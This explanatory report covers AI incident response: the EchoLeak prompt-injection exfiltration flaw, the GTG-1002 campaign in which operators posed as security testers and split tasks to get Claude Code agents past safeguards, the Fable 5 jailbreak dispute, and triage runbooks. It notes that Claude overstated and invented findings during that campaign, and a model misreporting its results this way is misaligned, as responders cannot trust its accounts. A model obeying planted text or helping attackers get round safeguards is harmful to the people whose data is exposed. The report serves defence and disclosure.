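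According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at Aim Labs contacted Microsoft about the EchoLeak vulnerability in January 2025. Microsoft finalised the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Suppose a company learns of EchoLeak that day. It uses Copilot and has also built its own assistant to answer customers' emails.

The company first records the claim. The evidence is strong because the researchers demonstrated the attack and Microsoft confirmed it as CVE-2025-32711. The severity is less clear. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Both entries describe a network attack that needs no privileges or user action. If the company's runbook sets deadlines by score, it should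 specify whose score to use. Neither score measures whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers.

The next step is to judge whether the flaw applies to the company's own assistant. Microsoft said it had fully mitigated the problem in Copilot and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, but the company's assistant may have the same weakness. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He identified three conditions that make a system vulnerable: access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The company's assistant meets all three because it reads customer records, opens emails from strangers and can load outside images.

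The team tests the attack on an isolated copy of its own assistant, because Copilot has since been repaired. It gives the copy an invented customer record and sets up a test server to receive it. Suppose the copy sends the record to the server in three of 20 attempts. The team stops the live assistant from loading outside images that afternoon, then works on a permanent fix.

If the company keeps full text for 30 days, a log search on 11 June can go back only to 12 May. Copilot was vulnerable from January at the latest until the fix in May, so the company has lost most or all of the records it needs. If it keeps a year of metadata for its own assistant, it can still find sessions in which an email from a stranger arrived shortly before a request to an unfamiliar address. If one of those requests carried a real customer's record, the company has an incident.

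Waiting to publish a technique until the flaw is fixed keeps other attackers from copying it, but customers who keep logs only briefly lose the chance to check whether it was used against them. A vendor could reduce this loss by asking customers to keep certain logs for longer, without explaining the flaw.

A customer may not have the relevant logs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which OpenAI fixed in early August 2025 after a report in June. The stolen data would have left from the service's servers, so the user's browser and the customer's machines might have recorded nothing. Before searching, responders should check whether the attack could have left a trace in the logs they hold. If it couldn't, they have to ask the provider to search.

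The company then adds a rule that raises an alert when its assistant reads a message from outside, opens records the request didn't call for and contacts an address that isn't on the approved list. The team adds the invented record and 50 wordings of the planted text to the evaluation suite. It schedules a review for September, or earlier if the assistant gains a new source of data or a new way to send data.

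### GTG-1002

Researchers reported EchoLeak before anyone was known to have used it, whereas the technique in the GTG-1002 case came to light because attackers were already using it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used groups of Claude Code agents against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

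Individual requests revealed little because the operators' software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and the operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, but does not say which monitor raised it. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, a rate no person could match by hand.

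Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out how far the operation reached. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large volume of data. Banning each account immediately limits the harm, but it also warns the operators and stops investigators from seeing what the group does next, because Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude.

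The transcripts were an unreliable record of what the group had achieved, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For instance, it claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. Here too, responders need to check an agent's account against the logs of the systems it acted on.

Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building prototypes to detect autonomous attacks earlier. In June 2026, almost nine months after the detection, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was still developing signals for some of the behaviour that had distinguished GTG-1002, such as carrying out many steps without human direction.

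Outsiders can check very little of the 2025 report. It names no victims, lists no addresses, hashes or accounts, and gives no evidence for attributing the operation to China. Its best-known claim is that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic bases this figure on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, but doesn't explain the calculation. A high request rate shows that the attack was automated, but not how many of the decisions Claude made, because an ordinary script can also send several requests a second.

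Anthropic's later reports have met the same objection. The National (2026) quotes an X user who dismissed the company's September 2026 claims as "more stuff that cannot be verified". One social-media post is weak evidence, but the complaint fairly describes the GTG-1002 report, because a bank that read it in November 2025 could not have searched its own logs for the group.

Anthropic's omission of indicators of compromise is partly defensible, because the group relied mainly on common open-source tools, whose hashes would also have matched many legitimate security tests. Anthropic also says it shared information privately with affected organisations and industry partners. But addresses and dates of activity would have given everyone else something to search for. The September 2026 report is more useful because it names GTG-20006's malware and has a section for indicators of compromise.

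Another case makes it more plausible that AI agents can run large parts of an attack, though it doesn't confirm what happened in the GTG-1002 case. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant, Google's security firm, investigated a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which an attacker used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents fixed problems and changed internet addresses without human help.

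### What the 2026 threat reports add

The most useful new information for monitoring is how fast attacks now move. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, too fast for a nightly review to stop them. In Mandiant's six-hour case, the attacker worked from inside the victim's cloud account, so the traffic came from legitimate addresses and a blocklist would have helped little.

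Attackers also steal access to AI services. Anthropic reports that criminals took AI keys from victims and used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A company that rents a model should treat unexplained use of its own account as a possible incident. The provider sees harmful requests made with a real customer's key, so it should contact the customer and revoke the key before deciding whether to close the account.

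An investigation can grow well beyond the activity that started it. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) explains how AI-generated social media posts led OpenAI to a supposed expert institute with copied academic work and an index that favoured Russia. CNA describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to edit articles and pitch them to news outlets under invented names. Nearly 100 of the articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. Requests to edit an article or write to an editor are ordinary, so an analyst has to connect the accounts and discover that the journalists don't exist.

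Threat reports also go out of date quickly. On 8 September 2026, Help Net Security quoted Google as having "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) appeared with the subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". According to Hindustan Times, it covers a tool that finds and exploits weaknesses with no human in the loop, and Google linked the tool to activity against French websites. A team that had postponed a monitor because of the September statement would have had to reconsider before the end of the year.

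The November report also affects how quickly a team should act on a vulnerability notice. AI agents can now compare a program before and after a security update, work out what the update fixed and build an attack on unpatched copies. Releasing a fix for software that customers install themselves therefore also helps attackers, so teams should decide within hours whether a notice applies to them. EchoLeak carried less of this risk because Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

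### What limits sharing

Some details need to stay secret, because an attacker will stop using addresses once a firm publishes them, and details of an intrusion can identify the victim. But secrecy also makes a report harder to use. CNA notes that OpenAI's October report didn't disclose how many accounts were involved or who ultimately ran them.

Companies also fear legal consequences. In CyberScoop's *CISA’s AI cybersecurity playbook calls for greater collaboration*, Sam Kinch, a former US cyber official now at the security vendor Tanium, says many firms were reluctant to give federal agencies details of incidents after the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They feared regulatory action or exposure of their data.

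The common formats for describing attacks are incomplete. Guru and colleagues could match all 13,873 of their observations to ATT&CK categories, but ATT&CK has no identifier for an AI agent that runs a whole attack by itself. If Anthropic had shared only a list of technique numbers, GTG-1002 would have looked like dozens of medium-risk actors. Anthropic is discussing additions to ATT&CK with MITRE. Until there are agreed identifiers, firms have to describe such behaviour in prose, and each recipient has to turn that description into a detection rule.

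To make sharing easier, CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry and other governments. The playbook, which grew out of two practice exercises in 2024, explains how the partners coordinate and includes a voluntary checklist of what to share, from the first detection to the technical analysis. Kinch welcomed it but warned that the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, had often taken weeks or months to pass reports from companies and local governments to other federal agencies.

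There is little evidence that CISA's playbook has solved the problem. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, ranks information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among priorities for AI security. It calls for dedicated, trusted systems for sharing. Several of its authors work for security companies that could profit from its recommendations, although the services named in their disclosure don't include sharing. The ranking suggests that experts still consider the need unmet, though it doesn't measure how many organisations have used the playbook.

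Another option is to make reporting compulsory. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers of advanced models notify a US government agency within 24 hours of discovering a national security incident. The agency could coordinate containment and require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards, which a voluntary group can't do. But Anthropic needed ten days to establish the extent of GTG-1002, so a notice after 24 hours would contain little about the attackers' behaviour. It could still include accounts and addresses, which other firms could search for immediately if the agency passed them on. The developer could describe the behaviour later.

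Firms can also make their voluntary reports easier to test without naming victims. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends sharing anonymised techniques after an incident. A useful report would include the dates, the order of the attacker's actions, the type of log in which each action appears, and the number of harmless sessions the firm's own detection rule flagged. Other firms could use that number to judge whether they have enough staff to run the rule.

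## When should a successful red-team exploit open an incident?

Suppose a red team gets a company's customer-service assistant to reveal another customer's record. The exploit proves that the assistant has a weakness. Whether the company also has an incident depends on where the weakness is and whether anyone else has used it.

As with a failed evaluation, a weakness in a version that only the development team can use is normally a release defect. If a log search finds that a stranger used the same exploit to obtain a record last month, the company has an incident, even if a later update fixed the fault.

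The hard case is a weakness in a live system with no sign of earlier use.

### The argument over live weaknesses

The case for sending a successful red-team exploit to the ordinary repair queue is that nothing has happened yet. The testers had permission, so their exploit doesn't meet the "without lawful authority" part of the federal definition of an incident. Conventional security teams treat such findings as vulnerabilities with repair deadlines and keep incident response for intrusions. There are also many such findings. OpenAI's security bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, or about one every two and a half days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. If each had opened an incident, the people on duty would soon have stopped treating incidents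 as urgent.

The argument for opening an incident is that engineers working from a repair queue decide when to fix the fault, but may never check whether somebody has already used it. An incident has an owner and a time limit, and it requires a log search.

The testers may also not be the first to find the weakness. Suppose it takes H hours of work on average to find, and that finds occur at random. Outsiders of equal skill who put in T hours will then find it with probability

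1 − e^(−T/H).

In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak (one that works on many different requests) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Washington think tank CNAS. If six hours were the average time needed, ten hours of outside effort would have an 81% chance of finding the same weakness. For a weakness that takes 1,700 hours on average, the chance would be 0.6%. A single find gives only a rough estimate of the average, and testers may have access that outsiders lack. Still, if a red team finds a weakness within a few hours, responders should assume that somebody else has found it too.

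A workable rule is to open a provisional incident when the harm is serious and an outsider could repeat the exploit. The owner then has, say, 24 hours to contain the weakness and search the logs for earlier use. Other findings go to the repair queue, but somebody still searches the logs. If the search covers the whole period the weakness was live and finds no earlier use, the owner closes the incident as a near-miss. If the logs don't go back that far, the owner should record earlier use as unknown.

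### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak of a deployed model led to a dispute, and there was no rule for when such a finding should open an incident to help settle it. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a restricted public version of its Mythos model. CNAS reports that within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it, apparently extracting information useful for cyberattacks. The government attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had only "verbal evidence" of it.

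On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source as saying that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, but gave no details of the threat. A letter imposing export controls arrived at about 5.30 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

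The controls applied only to foreign nationals. But as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

The repair was much narrower than the shutdown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes a single filter tuned to block the one technique that Amazon's researchers had flagged. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the export controls. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often.

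CNAS lists several responses short of a shutdown, including patching the specific jailbreak and limiting access to users with verified identities. Anthropic had neither ready that Friday evening. A runbook can rely only on containment measures that engineers have already built, so a company that may need to restrict a model to known users has to build the identity check first. Neither of the public positions CNAS quotes addresses whether an attacker had already used the technique, which would have been the most useful thing to know.

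### What settles severity

After restoring the model, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score combines four measures:

- Capability gain: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many distinct tasks or targets it works on.
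- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Reviewers can raise the level above the one set by the total, for instance when no repair is possible soon, but can't lower it. CNAS proposes similar measures and adds depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange or throughout an agent's long task.

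Capability gain is the most contestable measure, because a score of zero makes the finding CJS-0 regardless of the other three. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell then would have been severe, but it would now score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

That is reasonable for a public flaw, but less so when the comparison is with other AI models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had said other models had the same ability as the jailbroken Fable. If so, the disputed finding would rate at or near the bottom of Anthropic's own scale. If every developer compares its own weakness with its competitors', a jailbreak that works on all their models would count as no capability gain on any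 of them.

A responder also needs to know about live exposure and any evidence of earlier use, which neither scale scores. The table adds these two facts and applies all six to two invented findings about the customer-service assistant.

| Fact | It insults a competitor | It reveals another customer's record |
|---|---|---|
| Success over repeated attempts | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Breadth | One topic | Any customer |
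| Skill and cost | None; free | A patient amateur; a few dollars |
| Harm enabled | Embarrassment | Fraud or stalking |
| Live exposure | All users | All users, 200,000 records |
| Earlier use | None in a year of logs | None in 30 days of logs; earlier unknown |
| Decision | Repair queue | Provisional incident |

The exploit with the lower success rate is more serious. An attack that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, and a script can make 20 attempts in seconds.

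Detection changes that calculation. Suppose that the monitor flags each attempt with a probability of 20%, whether or not it succeeds, and that the company closes the account at the first flag. On each attempt, the attacker has an 8% chance of succeeding unseen and a 72% chance of failing unseen and trying again. The chance of getting a record before the account closes is

0.08 / (1 − 0.72) ≈ 29%.

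With three accounts it rises to 64%, so a red team should also report how easily an attacker can open a new account.

In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost differed more than a hundredfold between models, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That cost would deter a casual attacker but not an intelligence service, so a runbook should specify which attackers it is meant to address.

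### Whether anyone saw the attack

A red team's report usually focuses on which attacks worked. The same exercise can also measure detection, because the testers know exactly what they did and when.

Each attack therefore has two results: whether the safeguards stopped it and whether anybody noticed. An attacker who is blocked but not noticed can keep trying, while a successful attack may do very little damage if a responder sees it at once.

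Suppose testers carry out 50 successful exploits. Thirty raise an alert, and 12 of those alerts reach a responder in time, which the company has defined beforehand as before an attacker could have copied any data. Then

30 / 50 = 60% are detected, and

12 / 50 = 24% are handled.

A company that reports only its 60% detection rate will probably buy a better monitor. But if a perfect monitor raised 50 alerts and still only 40% reached a responder in time, the company would handle only 20 exploits. If it kept its present monitor and got every alert to a responder in time, it would handle 30. With only 50 exploits, these estimates are rough. The 95% interval is about 46% to 72% for detection and 14% to 37% for handling, and the uncertainty is even greater if the exploits are variations on a few techniques.

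The two exercises in CISA's advisory of August 2026 show the same gap between an alert and a response. The government body's security operations centre flagged nothing, although its tools produced alerts. According to *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026), the testers got into the centre staff's emails and saw low- and medium-severity alerts about their own activity arrive and go unanswered. The alerts were hard to spot among thousands of false positives, some with a higher severity.

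Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that staff eventually looked at one group of genuine alerts, but marked the activity as a false positive because they couldn't work out who owned the affected system or what it did. The organisation had several security centres that couldn't see each other's alerts, it had no written procedure for escalating an alert, and its analysts waited when they were unsure.

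The second organisation, a water utility, isolated the first three compromised workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes, so its own contacts had to give the testers a foothold for the exercise to continue. The testers then took full control of the network and reached every employee's email, but the defenders caught them again close to the systems that run the plant. In their headlines, Starks wrote that the water sector passed and Paganini wrote that both organisations were fully compromised. Both are right, because Starks was describing detection and Paganini was describing prevention.

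Two organisations that volunteered for a test can't show how common either outcome is. IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* quotes Crystal Morin of the security vendor Sysdig, who says the difference "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". That goes too far, since the government body's centres used different tools with no shared view. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) gives a more careful explanation, which is that the utility knew what normal activity looked like and let its defenders act quickly.

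As with the closed alert, if an AI agent with no listed owner starts reading customer records, the analyst on duty has nobody to ask whether it should. A red team can test this by running an exploit through an agent that is missing from the registry and seeing who responds to the alert.

### Telling a test from an attack

A good red team's activity looks like an attack. Anthropic says that legitimate security work includes gaining access, raising privileges and moving between machines, and that it differs from crime in who does it and under what authority. A monitor cannot determine either from prompts, so Fable 5 blocks most such requests from all users until Anthropic has better ways to identify trusted ones.

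Responders who mistake a test for an attack may shut down a service or call the police unnecessarily. Mistaking an attack for a test is usually worse, because the attacker can continue undisturbed. Attackers know they may be left alone if they pass for testers. The GTG-1002 operators, for example, told Claude that they worked for security firms.

Two or three people outside the response team should hold a list of the testers' accounts, addresses and working hours. They can then identify alerts from the exercise without telling every responder about it in advance, which would ruin it as a test of detection. Responders treat every alert as real until one of the list holders matches it to a specific session on the list. A similar technique or a date during the exercise isn't enough for a match. At the end, someone compares the closed alerts with the testers' own log. If responders closed 33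 alerts as part of the exercise and the testers caused only 30, the other three need an investigation.

AI agents used as red-teamers can cause incidents themselves, as the evaluation runs of 2026 showed. According to The Vanguard USA, the practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October limit the use of such agents to cases where an action outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems. The agencies also recommend red-teaming the monitors and having independent outsiders assess incident detection.

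Outside researchers aren't on any list of known testers, so their sessions look exactly like an attacker's until they report what they did. Bounty rules can help a little. OpenAI requires researchers to use only their own test accounts as victims, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. If a report names those accounts, responders can exclude the researcher's sessions from the log search and check whether any matching sessions remain.

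### Bounties and paid testing

Anthropic's test of its newer classifiers, published in January 2026, is the best documented. CNAS reports that the 198,000 attempts took more than 1,700 hours. That is about two attempts a minute, so an "attempt" was probably often a single message. The testers found no universal jailbreak, but the result covers only one set of safeguards and one group of testers. According to Anthropic's model card for Fable 5, released five months later, AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agents' longer tasks within days.

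OpenAI runs two public bug bounty programmes. The older one pays for conventional security flaws. The Safety Bug Bounty, launched on 26 March 2026, pays for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as vulnerabilities, such as planted text that takes over an agent. The behaviour must be reproducible at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). This threshold saves reviewers from investigating flukes, but it is a poor measure of severity. A hijack that works one time in ten wouldn't qualify, yet if it were sent by email to 1,000 agents, it would take over about 100 of them.

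The programme excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in occasional private campaigns on particular harms such as biological risk. One team triages both public programmes and may move a report between them. The time limit in a runbook should start on the day the report first arrives, so that a transfer does not reset it.

Rewards for finding flaws are rising. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top payment for exceptional critical findings to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). It also plans an AI-powered security sprint with outside researchers (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company relaunched its public contest in October with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models,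 and links the change to the spread of agents. We can't tell from totals such as OpenAI's 409 rewarded flaws whether systems are getting harder to break unless we also know how many researchers took part and how many hours they spent. Laboratories should publish those figures along with the findings.

### Reports from outside researchers

A researcher who finds a dangerous jailbreak outside these programmes may have nowhere to send it. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let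 a reporter flag an answer but not describe the method behind it. Google argues that these problems take long-term work to fix, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute.

Legal protection is uncertain too. Security programmes often include a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue researchers who act in good faith. But testing a model for harmful answers breaches most developers' usage policies, and a safe harbour may not cover jailbreaks if the programme excludes them. OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that pay for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, but researchers must sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even repaired flaws. It isn't clear whether these researchers may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

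Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open, though it doesn't pay. Anyone can submit without such an agreement, tell other affected companies and publish once the timing is agreed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the government's intervention in June, not to the size of the risk. They also suggest that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from acknowledging reports, since a written record could later help prove negligence. That is plausible, but reports could equally go unanswered because developers have too few staff to handle them.

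Several proposals would have a third party handle reports between the researcher and the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that grades each report, notifies every affected laboratory and the relevant government bodies at once, and allows publication after a limited period for repairs. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, so he knows the problem first-hand but might also gain work from a clearinghouse. CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA receive the reports, reproduce each jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. Some researchers will hesitate to hand a working exploit to an intelligence agency. Any central collection of working exploits would also be a target for theft, so it should hold only the detail its graders need.

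*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced a working prototype, FLARE-AI, in July. FLARE-AI lets anyone file a single report about any general-purpose AI system and routes it to everyone who needs it. So far, only a few organisations have agreed to receive reports. One is the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established clearinghouse for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff review each report, arrange disclosure with the affected companies where warranted, and can issue a CVE number.

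*FLARE-AI* (2026), the paper behind the tool, audited 12 existing reporting systems and found that recipients lack standardised information they can triage. To fix this on its own form, a company should ask for the model version, the dates, the number of attempts and successes, the accounts used and who else knows. A named person should also acknowledge each report within a day or two, because a researcher who hears nothing may publish.

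## How do the four sources feed one response process?

Suppose someone at an insurer does read a researcher's report. The insurer's AI assistant reads documents that policyholders upload, looks up their policies and emails them replies. At 09:10 on a Monday, the researcher writes that text hidden in an uploaded document can make the assistant email a policy record to an outside address. She has tested this only on two policies of her own, and she attaches screenshots.

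The insurer has an evaluation suite, a production monitor, analysts who read threat reports and a red team, and any of these may already have produced relevant evidence. If that evidence sits in separate lists, the engineer on duty sees only a claim from a stranger.

### One record for every signal

The engineer opens an intake record, in the same form that the insurer uses for a monitor's alert or a failed evaluation.

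| Field | What to write down | The insurer's record on Monday morning |
|---|---|---|
| Times | When the event happened, when the signal arrived, when somebody first read it | Friday; Monday 09:10; Monday 09:12 |
| Source | Who or what produced the signal, and whether it is first-hand | Outside researcher, first-hand |
| Claim | What the source observed, kept apart from what it inferred | Observed: two of her own records sent. Inferred: any record is at risk |
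| Model and configuration | Versions of the model, system prompt, tools, data sources and monitor | Live assistant, release 41, email tool on |
| Evidence | What exists and where to find it | Six screenshots; no session identifiers yet |
| Reproduction | Attempts and successes | None yet |
| Exposure | Who can use the faulty version, and whose data it can reach | All users; 400,000 policyholders |
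| Potential harm | The worst plausible result | Fraud against policyholders |
| Strength of evidence | Claimed, reproduced, seen in use or harm confirmed | Claimed |
| Confidence | The estimated chance that the claim is true, with a reason | 50%; the screenshots are consistent |
| Use | Internal or external | External |
| Related records | Links to other signals | None yet |
| Owner and deadline | Who decides, and by when | Engineer on duty; 09:40 |
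| Containment | What responders have done, and when | None yet |

The configuration field needs the most detail, because two teams can both write "current version" and mean different systems. The model's name may stay the same while the system prompt or the tools change, and a test on last week's configuration can't confirm or rule out a problem reported in this week's. Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted detailed records of models, data sources, agents and outside suppliers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also wanted common formats for documenting incidents, so that one organisation could use another's records.

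Evidence strength and confidence need separate fields. The evidence field records what people have established so far, and the confidence field records the owner's estimate of the probability that the claim is true. A number is better than "likely" for this estimate, because one engineer may use the word to mean 55% and another to mean 90%.

The record should link to the logs instead of copying them, so that customers' data doesn't spread into another system. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) lists what those logs should contain, including who performed each action and a session identifier. Without the identifier, responders would have to guess from timestamps which log entries match the researcher's screenshots.

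### Removing duplicates and linking related records

The engineer searches for other records about the assistant and finds three:

- A forum post from Sunday, in which the same researcher describes the same flaw.
- An alert from 11 days earlier. The assistant had read an upload and then emailed an unfamiliar address, and an analyst closed the alert because the customer's account was valid.
- A red-team finding from March that the assistant sometimes obeyed text inside scanned images. The repair covered only images.

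The forum post duplicates the report. The same person wrote both, so the post adds no evidence, and the engineer merges the two. But the flaw is now public, which makes it more urgent, and the engineer should note this in the merged record.

The alert and the red-team finding concern separate events, so the engineer links them to the report without merging them. If the insurer merged every record about one weakness, 40 attacks would become a single entry and nobody would count the victims. The alert is worth reopening because it shows the same sequence of actions as the researcher's screenshots. This match doesn't yet prove an attack, because the customer may have asked for that email.

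Software can suggest links between records, but only if it matches on rare details. Two hundred open records make 19,900 pairs (200 × 199 / 2). If 5% of unrelated pairs mention the same tool, linking on tool names produces about 1,000 false links. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 shares an outside email address, linking on addresses produces about two.

### Deciding how urgent the signal is

The table below combines potential harm, live exposure and strength of evidence into a severity from 4 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The cells are examples, and each company has to fill in its own before an incident. "Open" means an incident begins. "Page" means somebody calls the owner at any hour. "Pause" means software may suspend the affected feature without waiting for a person.

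| Potential harm and live exposure | Claimed | Reproduced | Seen in use | Harm confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, not live | 4: record it | 4: repair queue | Recheck exposure | Recheck exposure |
| Minor, live | 4: record it | 4: repair queue, log search | 3: open | 3: open |
| Serious, not live | 4: test before release | 3: block the release | Recheck exposure | Recheck exposure |
| Serious, live to a small group | 3: owner decides that day | 2: open, page | 2: open, page, pause | 1: open, page, pause |
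| Serious, live to everyone | 3: page | 2: open, page, pause | 2: open, page, pause | 1: open, page, pause |

A version is live if it can affect anyone outside the team building it. If there is evidence that somebody has used a version marked as not live, the exposure field is wrong. "Harm confirmed" also covers a confirmed breach of a limit, such as a test agent contacting an outsider. If attackers are using a technique elsewhere and the company's system meets all the conditions for it, the owner should treat the technique as reproduced. A developer whose model could contribute to mass casualties needs another row, in which a credible claim is enough to open an incident.

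No claim permits an automatic pause, because otherwise anybody with an email account could switch off the service. The owner can still pause a feature by hand. This is worth doing when

P > C / H,

where P is the chance that the claim is true, C is the hourly cost of the pause and H is the harm that the pause would prevent each hour if the claim were true. Suppose the insurer can hold the assistant's emails to any address that isn't on the customer's policy. The hold costs $600 an hour in staff time, and a real attack would do $20,000 of harm an hour. The hold is then worth it if the claim has more than a 3% chance of being true. Switching off the whole assistant would cost $30,000 an hour, so on these figures it would not be worth doing even if the claim were certain.

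The researcher's claim falls in the bottom-left cell, at severity 3. The engineer pages the owner, who places the hold at 09:35. The hold lapses after four hours unless the owner renews it.

A monitor that stops working is also a reason to pause. According to The Vanguard USA, the practices NIST, NSA and CISA published in October call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended activity.

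### From a reproduced attack to confirmed harm

The evaluation team tries the attack 200 times on an isolated copy of the assistant, with invented policies. The insurer tolerates a success rate of up to 1% for attacks of this kind. By 13:00, the attack has succeeded 12 times, a rate of 6%, with a 95% interval of about 3.5% to 10%. If the true rate were 1%, 12 or more successes would occur in about one in a million such tests.

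The evidence is now "reproduced", so severity rises to 2 and the insurer opens a provisional incident. The table also permits a pause without anyone's approval, so from 13:00 the hold stays until somebody lifts it, rather than lapsing if the owner does nothing.

Microsoft expects a company to be able to carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the root cause. Because the 60 minutes start at declaration, a company can meet this target even if it declares the incident late. If the insurer had done nothing until it declared the incident at 13:00 and then held the emails at 13:50, it would have met the target almost five hours after the report arrived. Measuring from the report's arrival is stricter and shows how long customers were exposed.

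Microsoft divides repair into three stages. In the first hour, responders block known bad inputs, turn on filters or restrict access. Microsoft considers lists of blocked inputs useful only for triage. Over the first 24 hours, responders extend these measures to variants of the attack, which in this case would include other wordings and scanned images. The third stage, fixing the source, takes days or weeks. The insurer might change the email tool so that it can't send a policy record to an address that isn't on the policy, whatever the assistant has read.

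The right containment depends on how the system works. CoSAI suggests disabling an agent's tools, quarantining a data source for a system that retrieves documents, and resetting the memory of a system that has persistent memory. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in the May workshop warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services. Responders then have to restrict the agent's permissions. The insurer would revoke the assistant's permission to send email everywhere the assistant runs.

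A company can check beforehand whether it could contain an incident this narrowly. Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) rates an AI system on observability, which is whether its operators can see what it is doing and why, and controllability, which is whether they can stop or change its behaviour. Operators need both, because they tend to shut down too much when they can't see which part failed, and the damage continues if they can see the fault but can't stop it. The insurer can both see and control what its email tool does. If a supplier ran the tool, the insurer might see each message leave but be unable to hold it.

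CoSAI advises responders to make forensic copies before containment, whereas Microsoft puts containment before investigation. Responders can follow both if software automatically saves the session when it applies a pause. If the software can't do this, responders follow the order set in the runbook.

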